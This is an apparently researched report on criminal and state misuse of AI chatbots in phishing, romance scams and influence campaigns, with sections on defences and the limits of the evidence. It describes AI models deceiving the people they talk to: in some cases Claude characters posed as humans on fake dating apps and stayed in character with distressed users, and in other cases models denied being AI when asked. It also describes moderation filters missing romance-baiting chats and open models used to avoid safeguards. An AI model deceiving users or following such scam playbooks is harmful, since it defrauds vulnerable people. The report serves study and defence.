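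The operator in China who used Claude to profile and approach Uyghurs in Syria got further. Anthropic says Claude also translated the replies, so some messages must have started conversations. It is unknown whether anyone agreed to cooperate or revealed anything useful. The case also can't show how much the profiles helped, because a fluent message in the local dialect might have got an answer without them.

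Both operators seem to have wanted recruits, and one recruit in the right place might make up for hundreds of failed attempts. Average click rates are therefore a poor measure of the danger from this kind of approach. The cases are also weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who need a steady income from many victims.

Email security companies see more of that everyday crime. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) describes criminals' use of AI in email campaigns as much sloppier than the warnings suggest. Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, so it would have more to gain from exaggerating the threat, which makes this judgement more credible. But its investigators may recognise AI more easily in careless emails than in good ones.

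Francia and colleagues conclude that crime statistics can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted, because some sources count complaints and others count confirmed break-ins.

### Training and technical defences

Many employers train their staff to recognise phishing, but evidence on whether this works is mixed. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested training on 12,511 people at an American financial technology company and concluded that *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. Czybik and colleagues cite studies on both sides. At their university, 4.1% of staff clicked on the password-reset email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two similar exercises in 2024. Staff may have learned from the training, but the earlier exercises covered different groups of employees, and more people may have been on holiday this time.

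Specific warnings may help more, at least for a while. In the phone experiment, the strongest warning cut the success rate by more than half. Of the 116 participants who didn't give the information away, 48 put the caller off without accusing them of anything, for instance by suggesting an email to the company or a transfer to a colleague. Employers can make this a routine, so that staff don't have to decide whether a caller is lying. Ana could do the same by ringing the pension office on a number from an old letter.

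No realistic amount of training will stop every click. If 50 employees each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that none of them does is about 0.5%. Halving each person's risk raises that chance to only about 8%. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and argues that employers should also measure how often people give away passwords and how often they report an attack. A quick report from one employee can protect the others because the security team can then delete the email from their inboxes.

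Filters have trouble with tailored emails because the text looks like ordinary correspondence. Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial security systems, which flagged only one, so the exception in the spam filter probably made little difference to the result. The researchers note that a filter could have caught their campaign by its repeated sender names. A real attacker might also reuse names or domains, but can change them once defenders notice.

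Language models may make better phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and it flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails, including all the machine-written ones. It did worst on ordinary phishing, missing 10 of 53 emails. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the tailored emails the researchers had sent to real people. Screening a thousand emails cost $3 to $9.

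Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Even a 1% rate would be a serious problem for an organisation that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day, because the filter would hold up 1,000 of them. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models to check their emails and rewrite them until they pass.

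Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting unnecessary personal details online, though they accept that a university can't hide the names and roles of its staff. Their results suggest that deleting only some details may not help much, since people with short profiles clicked more often than those with long ones. An attacker who can find only a person's job and current project may already have enough for a convincing email.

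The most dependable defences limit the damage after someone has clicked. If an account requires a second proof of identity, a stolen password may not be enough to open it. Employers can also restrict what each account can reach, so that one mistake doesn't expose the whole organisation. Banks can also protect people at home. One volunteer who clicked in the Californian study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real phishing scam by declining the transaction.

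## Chatbots that win trust in order to defraud

A phishing email needs only a moment's trust, which click rates roughly measure, but romance fraud takes much longer. The fraudster poses as a possible partner or close friend, wins the target's affection and then makes up a reason to need money. In a variant called romance baiting, the fraudster recommends a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Journalists often call this "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it degrades the victims. Criminal gangs run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking.

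### Hook, line and sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, divides romance baiting into three stages: the hook, the line and the sinker.

The scam begins when a worker messages huge numbers of people, often pretending to have the wrong number. Suppose Ana, the fictional retired nurse, gets a text addressed to Mary. She replies that she isn't Mary, and the worker apologises charmingly and keeps talking. Over the first few chats, the worker finds out her age, job, family background, hobbies, daily routine and experience of investing. The gang drops people who have little money, answer rarely or keep raising doubts, but it would probably keep pursuing a widow with a pension and free evenings.

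The line lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day, asks whether Ana has slept and eaten, shares her interests and tells her an invented life story. Now and then the worker claims to be doing well from investments. Ana supplies her own profile in these chats, so the worker doesn't have to infer one from her posts.

In the sinker stage, a senior fraudster takes over the account. Ana puts a small sum into a fake trading platform, watches it grow and may even withdraw a little. The fraudster then presses her to invest much more. When she tries to get her money back, the fraudster invents fees and technical errors until she has nothing left or gives up. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

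The middle stage suits a language model because it consists of friendly, repetitive text. A clumsy reply rarely ruins it, since the sender can apologise and carry on. The last stage is short and leaves much less room for error. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs give this stage to their most skilled people, who have to improvise when a target resists.

The middle stage also takes up most of the labour. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled the extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers based this on floor plans sketched by trafficking survivors and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. Other gangs may divide the work differently. The 87% figure covers staff whose work a model might take over, and doesn't measure how many have been replaced.

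### What the compounds already do with models

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, but 30 were more senior or specialised, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In late 2024, the researchers began asking about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

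They mainly used it to polish the tone of drafts, translate messages, or write replies to conversations they pasted in. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Fewer than 35% described experiments with more automation, such as having a model write opening messages or help one worker handle several chats at once. Some gangs had automated the hook, but nobody reported a model running the whole middle stage.

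Insiders gave cost as the main reason, saying that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that gangs can also make money by ransoming the workers. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that relatives had to pay $40,000 before the worker could leave Myanmar.

Some gangs buy software with language models built in. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, examines two sets of tools that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One set translated chats in more than 100 languages and included a role-playing chatbot based on GPT-4. A worker could give the chatbot information about a profession and get suggested replies that fit the role. The other set could generate automatic replies, transfer targets between workers and track changes in the targets'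 emotions.

C4ADS learned what the software could do from its code, its advertising and interviews with scammers. C4ADS is less certain how workers used each function. For example, it thinks managers probably used the emotion tracking to check whether their staff were making progress.

AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said he had four days to make each person fall in love, and often chatted with more than 100 people at once. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them probably received very little of his attention.

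According to AP, a blockchain analysis found that buyers of this kind of software had taken in tens of millions of dollars. This is better evidence than fraudsters' own claims because it traces actual payments, but it doesn't show how much the buyers would have made without AI.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could handle the middle stage alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Extra software let the agent remember previous days and start conversations, and made it text at a human pace.

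The chatbot and the human partner had similar invented backgrounds and followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) did what the chatbot asked and about four (18%) did what the person asked.

The volunteers also trusted the chatbot more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the person. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The difference in ratings of reliability could have been due to chance. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the chatbot, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

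Greenberg reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was a machine. But when the researchers revealed at the end that one of each volunteer's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as when fraud victims suddenly see warning signs they had explained away. But hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The chats must have contained clues, so a warning at the start might have helped people notice them.

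### How much the experiment can show

With only 22 people, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the chatbot and from 7% to 39% for the human partner. Each volunteer received both requests, so a fair test compares those who agreed only to the chatbot's with those who agreed only to the person's. The result depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the chatbot's, six people agreed only to the chatbot's request and none only to the person's. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If none of the four installed the chatbot's app, the split would be ten to four, and the figure would be about 18%. The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger (*P* = 0.007).

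The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the chatbot asked people to try a productivity app that it said it had written. Some people who would try a friend's own app as a favour might not bother with a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious. They could have avoided both problems by swapping the apps between the two partners for half of the volunteers.

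The chatbot also wasn't competing against a real fraudster. According to the paper, the human partners were people from a university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced criminals would probably do better. The chatbot may have won partly because it always had time to listen, which is an advantage of cheap labour more than of superior skill. That advantage might also hold against real scammers, since a trafficked worker with 100 conversations open doesn't have much time to listen.

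Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, some because they lost interest. The rest had agreed to chat every day, but a real target can stop replying. So the experiment doesn't show how well a chatbot could keep a stranger talking in the first few days, when many targets drop out.

Installing a free app also carries much less risk than sending money. The volunteers knew that a research team had introduced them to their partners, so they had good reason to feel safe. In a real case, the target might have months to become attached, but would also have friends and a bank who might object. The 46% figure gives some idea of whether a chatbot could prepare people for the handover to a human fraudster, but not of how many would then pay.

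### Why harmless talk gets past the filters

AI companies offer developers filters that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective on conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. These included 250 week-long romance-baiting chats that stopped before the extraction stage. For comparison, the researchers added ordinary chats, tax scams and overpayment scams, in which the fraudster asks for the return of money supposedly paid by mistake. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged at least one message in it.

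| Type of conversation | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper says that the filters detected none of the romance baiting. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but the researchers read these and found that every flag was a mistake. In one, the filter had classified a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

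OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly screen for abusive language, and they missed the other scams as well. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams. Those contain threats and urgent demands for money, whereas a scammer using romance baiting may only ask whether someone has had lunch. The harm lies in the sender's purpose, which isn't evident from the message. A filter strict enough to block such messages would also block messages between many real couples.

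Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at whole conversations for a pattern, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. But if a person takes over from the chatbot before money comes up, the company that runs the model sees only the friendly part. The messaging service carries the whole conversation, but can't read it if the messages are end-to-end encrypted.

AI companies also try to stop their models from posing as people. In 2025, the researchers gave three models the same kind of fictional character and put five direct questions or challenges to each, such as asking whether it was a bot. They repeated each one 20 times per model, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

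They repeated the test with newer models in 2026. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner said the deception was unethical. When simply asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the original study didn't reflect its current safeguards, and that Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of Anthropic's own simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably included the request for money, which is much easier to recognise.

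*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) also found that the leading models' safeguards held up when the researchers tried to run romance scams in a simulated online environment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may refuse to take part in an obvious scam but agree to play a friendly character, which may be all the middle stage requires.

### When a machine becomes cheaper than a captive

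Fraudsters can also avoid the companies' safeguards by running an open model themselves. Francis and colleagues found that very small models couldn't run a romance scam, but medium-sized open ones could. These models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour in a scam centre.

As a made-up example, suppose each target takes 30 hours of conversation and one in 20 pays. The gang then needs 600 hours of work for each paying victim, which would cost $1,350 at $2.25 an hour, the average world wage that Heiding and colleagues use. A 90% cut in that cost would reduce it to $135, so the gang could profit from people with only a few hundred dollars to lose.

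This doesn't necessarily contradict the insiders who said that trafficked labour was cheaper, because they were comparing it with the price of commercial models in 2024 and 2025, while Francis and colleagues tested open models in late 2026. Gangs that collect ransoms for their workers would also lose that income if they switched to chatbots. And a simulation can show what a conversation costs to produce, but not how many real people would fall for the scam.

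If gangs switch to chatbots, fewer people may be held captive in the compounds. The fraud could also become harder to find. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that a gang could then work from a two-bedroom apartment.

### Four cases, from translation to full conversation

The cases that AI companies have published differ in how much of the conversation the model handled.

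In the operation that OpenAI called "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers, and sometimes as American officials, and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. They did most of the work themselves, but used ChatGPT to translate messages into the style of an American lawyer, write promotional posts for fake law firms and create a fake bar association card. To win trust, they promised to charge nothing until the client had the money back, but then asked for deposits or a 15% "service fee".

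They tailored this scheme to people who had already lost money and badly wanted it back, but OpenAI doesn't describe any profiling of individuals. Messages that the fraudsters typed into ChatGPT suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion. Those figures cover all recovery scams, whether or not the offenders used a chatbot.

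Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot that sold fraudsters help with romance scams. The bot gave them access to several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence. It wrote replies for different stages of a scam in several languages and used other models to improve profile pictures. In one exchange, a user asked it to compliment a potential victim.

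The bot therefore drafted replies and could tailor them to the recipient, but its users still ran the scams. It had more than 10,000 users a month, some of whom may only have been curious. Anthropic gives no figures for victims or losses, so the case shows demand for emotionally skilful writing but not whether the writing worked.

The romance scam in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case was more automated. The gang, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an automated receptionist, a flirtatious chatbot that asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted. After more chat on Telegram, some of it automated, a "mentor" who used ChatGPT pressed him to complete "missions" that required payment, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

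The gang aimed the ads at a group and used each man's answers to guide what followed. It also set a "kill" value for every victim, the amount it hoped to take in a final payment, and had ChatGPT include these values in daily reports. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200, to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, apparently by mistake.) The gang's messages suggest it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but that number and its daily income are only its own claims.

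The most automated case is a network of more than 20 fake dating apps that Anthropic described in 2026. About three-quarters of the profiles shown to the apps' American users were characters played by Claude, though the Chinese studio behind the apps told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

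Claude held these conversations without a human operator, guiding each user through a fixed series of stages. Most of the tailoring came from its replies to what the user wrote. The studio also hired people for jobs Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Another model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from.

This goes further than anything the compound workers described, perhaps because the studio made its money differently. A romance-baiting gang eventually has to persuade someone to make a large investment. The apps charged users to keep chatting after their allowance ran out, so the studio didn't need a skilled fraudster to take over.

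The message counts are more reliable than the gangs' accounts of their own success because they come from activity that Anthropic could observe. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent. It says Claude kept going because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception were visible within a conversation. In a few cases, including some where users said they were seriously ill or in distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

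### What official figures count as AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. The count included complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. There were 22,364 such complaints, with reported losses of $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts losses across all complaints at $20.877 billion, so the AI-related ones accounted for about 4%.

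| Complaints to the FBI's centre in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.877 billion |
| All complaints referring to AI | $893 million |
| Investment fraud, with or without AI | $8.6 billion |
| Investment fraud linked to AI | $632 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud, with or without AI | $929 million |

The investment figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the romance figure comes from IC3 itself. The two categories overlap, because someone who falls in love online and then puts money into a fake investment could reasonably report it as either.

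The FBI says that the AI figures may be too low. Victims can't report a chatbot they didn't notice, and a fluent translation leaves few signs that one was used. But the count could also include cases where the victim wrongly suspected AI, or where the fraudster merely claimed that an investment used it. It also covers fake videos and voices. The $893 million therefore doesn't measure how much chatbots helped to steal.

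KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that losses to romance scams rose by 38% in a year. According to PPC Land, losses across all complaints rose by 26% in 2025. Romance fraud thus seems to have grown faster than online crime as a whole, but these figures don't establish whether chatbots were the reason.

Criminal cases can provide firmer figures for individual schemes. Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026) describes twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman who admitted defrauding people through dating apps. Their victims lived in 25 American states, Germany and Austria. The scheme used AI to produce video, one of the jobs for which the studio behind the fake dating apps had still needed people.

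## How influence campaigns have used chatbots

A propagandist can tailor a message to Ana, the fictional retired nurse, at four levels. From least to most specific, the propagandist can write in her language, about the hospital ward closures in her region, for a group such as retired nurses, or for Ana alone. Experiments show what a model can do at each level, but only real campaigns show which levels propagandists use.

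OpenAI and Anthropic described 18 influence operations in five reports between February and October 2026. They rated most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, whose highest rating is Category Six.

### Language and region

In an operation that OpenAI called "No Bell", one user, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write articles and posts about African politics for Facebook pages made to look like news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A manager sent instructions and detailed edits in Russian. Some of the content covered local matters, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

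African news websites published many of the longer articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The photograph used for him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but the articles on real news sites put the operation at the low end of Category Four.

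"Trolling Stone" got the same rating for the same reason. Its users, in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably two other countries, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. At least one had links to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. People chose the message and set the quotas, including 20 posts a day from each fake account. ChatGPT translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and wrote comments on them, so the operation was mostly commenting on its own material. The main exception was a campaign against the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Fake accounts complained about this under the magazine's posts about music.

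The dialect helped these accounts pass as Argentine, but OpenAI describes no attempt to write differently for different kinds of Argentines. It also describes no such tailoring by "Fish Food", which supplied text to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Fish Food's users wrote their instructions in Russian and got posts in Russian, English and Spanish. They also asked for batches of short comments, which then appeared on accounts with no declared link to Rybar. The variation among the comments was meant to make one author look like several people, not to suit different readers.

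One "Fish Food" user also asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the largest with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of the on-the-ground activity these proposals described. It rated the operation at the top of Category Three because the posts spread widely across social media, where Rybar already had a large following.

The French advertising agency LKM Company tailored its articles to political leanings as well as countries. According to Anthropic, the agency used Claude to write or rewrite stories for about 70 invented news sites, all with imaginary journalists. It sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. In September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, each in a tone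 suited to its region.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. It promoted them through about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. Few real people seem to have responded, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two, although Anthropic also stopped the operation early. The network's political positions appear to have depended on who was paying, as with a service Anthropic exposed in 2025 that ran bot personas for clients. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the Congolese conflict, but only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo.

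Other operators already had a broadcaster to carry their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner reportedly created in 2017. The operator chose the topics and supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which Claude turned into scripts and posts that read like a local journalist's work. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia and the Central African president, and recommended which employees to dismiss. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it.

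Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users did similar work for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles. Another wrote captions and voiceover scripts for RT's English-language newsroom. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to words that RT broadcast. It did not rate these four accounts.

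Three Iranian state-linked groups used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals and to turn official intelligence bulletins into content in six languages. One user described the job of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that the message should seem to come from independent foreigners. Dozens of activists in one of the groups repackaged and distributed the material. Anthropic rated the three groups together as Category Three after finding their content on several platforms.

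### Groups

The most ambitious targeting of groups was in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold an election-manipulation platform to paying clients. The operators used Claude to build software that combined census data, election data and millions of voter records, and used it to profile and target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and the monarchy.

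The platform also controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote real Malaysian journalism and articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets for the site, and the operators removed the outlets' names. They also produced false intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and several civil-society groups.

This sounds like the microtargeting that the new-threat view predicts, but there is little evidence of what the targeting achieved. Anthropic gives no example of a message written for a particular constituency. The most specific order it describes, a request for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account, was much cruder. The platform's dashboards showed figures in the millions for one senior official, but the company selling it had a reason to make it look effective. The operators sought a contract with Malaysia's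 communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread into real communities, and rated the operation Category Two.

A surveillance project went further in profiling people from their writing. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence score for each guess. The system sorted people into urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural groups. The operator also had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. A campaign would need these steps to tailor posts to each group, but Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and doesn't think anyone had used the invented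 accounts.

Two Chinese operations put more effort into creating fake personas than into studying their audience. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, the ChatGPT users probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants, including workers, students, mothers and clerks. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills, which their fake accounts posted alongside links to real news stories.

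A complaint about electricity bills may be more convincing if it seems to come from a mother who has to pay them. The operators could create this impression without knowing anything about individual readers. They did write to at least one individual, a YouTuber in the United States who had once been a police officer in China. Posing as immigrants, they encouraged the YouTuber to talk about American policy failures. In one work report, they also proposed testing different topics and audiences on Facebook and buying advertisements there, but OpenAI doesn't report any results.

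In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, one user called the fake accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users asked for bulk comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. They also asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated both campaigns Category One.

A Kenyan operator also wanted volume and asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic notes that the operator had decided on the political message before using Claude, which added quantity and a natural tone. This operation was also Category One. A fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh, which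 aimed simple stories at rural supporters of one party, reached Category Three.

### Individuals

A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a large effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others and more than 100 tactics. People did much of the work, but the teams also ran Chinese models on their own machines for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but found online activity that closely matched several of the claims.

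Operators tailored many of the tactics to individual targets. They spread a false obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. They created dozens of accounts imitating the account of another critic, Hui Bo, so that people searching for Hui would find the fakes. The user also described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements.

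This tailoring was meant to frighten people or drive them offline, whereas most research on tailored messages is about persuasion. The operators needed facts about their targets, such as names, relatives and addresses, and a personality score would have added little. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't establish that the operation was responsible. Hui and two other targets were still active.

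OpenAI didn't rate these operations. The user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. That suggests the unit had little success with the public, though a threat can work even if only its target sees it.

Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, came closer to tailored persuasion. At least four of them worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political wing. They shared an AI agent that used Claude and kept long-term instructions in its memory. A committee and several layers of editors approved the work. The operation collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, grouping them by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

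The operators then had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his writing style. Posing as him, it held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The operation also analysed about 52,000 messages to produce psychological dossiers on dozens of people.

The agent was therefore imitating the style of someone the recipients knew, rather than the recipients' own style. The operators had a large sample of writing to copy, while the researchers who tested imitations of Amazon customers had only short reviews.

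The profiles and dossiers could have helped the operators choose what to say to each person, and Anthropic thinks that was probably the purpose of the groupings. But the only message Anthropic describes in any detail was a false news headline that went to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic says the operation aimed to recruit people inside Iran, but doesn't report that anyone joined. It rated the operation Category Two because the public content spread mainly through the movement's own media.

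In another case, Anthropic said with high confidence that a single operator was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and on United Nations investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. There is no evidence of what anyone did with the files. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview says that a speaker delivered such testimony, but its case study says the company couldn't confirm whether any had reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three.

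The clearest case of messages tailored to personal profiles comes from espionage. The operator in China targeting Uyghurs in Syria collected chats from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and rated how approachable they were. It then helped write recruitment messages, some offering payment for information. The operator also told Claude to act as an Arabic-speaking expert and check whether the messages suited the target's psychology. Even here, details of people's circumstances, such as debts or relatives in China, seem to have been more useful than details of their personalities or writing styles.

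### False credentials and office work

Some operations tried to look authoritative rather than tailor their messages. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an Israeli community of experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute and replies to real writers on the newsletter platform Substack. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article, about migration, was published under the name of an Australian food scientist.

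Many of the listed experts had no connection with the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted one who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute existed. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute disputed press coverage, but according to Brandt it didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

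OpenAI's evidence indicates that the operation used ChatGPT to write isolated promotional posts. The article's introduction describes a larger role, saying that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute. The website's articles were mostly copies, and some other text seems to have been poorly machine-translated. For example, that text called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its other posts got few views. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

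OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more campaigns of this kind. In one of them, "Dark Clark", Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America through an invented person, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local people who apparently thought the work was genuine. They did much of the centre's published research.

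The operators behind the "False Front" influence operations mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In a minority of cases, they used it to create campaign content, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

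NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains why OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the first operation to receive that rating. In their reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

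This hoax used a historical grievance that matters in Poland, so it was tailored to a nation at most. It also needed a school, two news outlets and a politician to pass the story on. The operators' reports alone are not reliable evidence of success, because the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused. The news coverage and the politician's response are better evidence that the story spread, but they don't show that it changed anyone's view of Ukraine in Poland or Peru.

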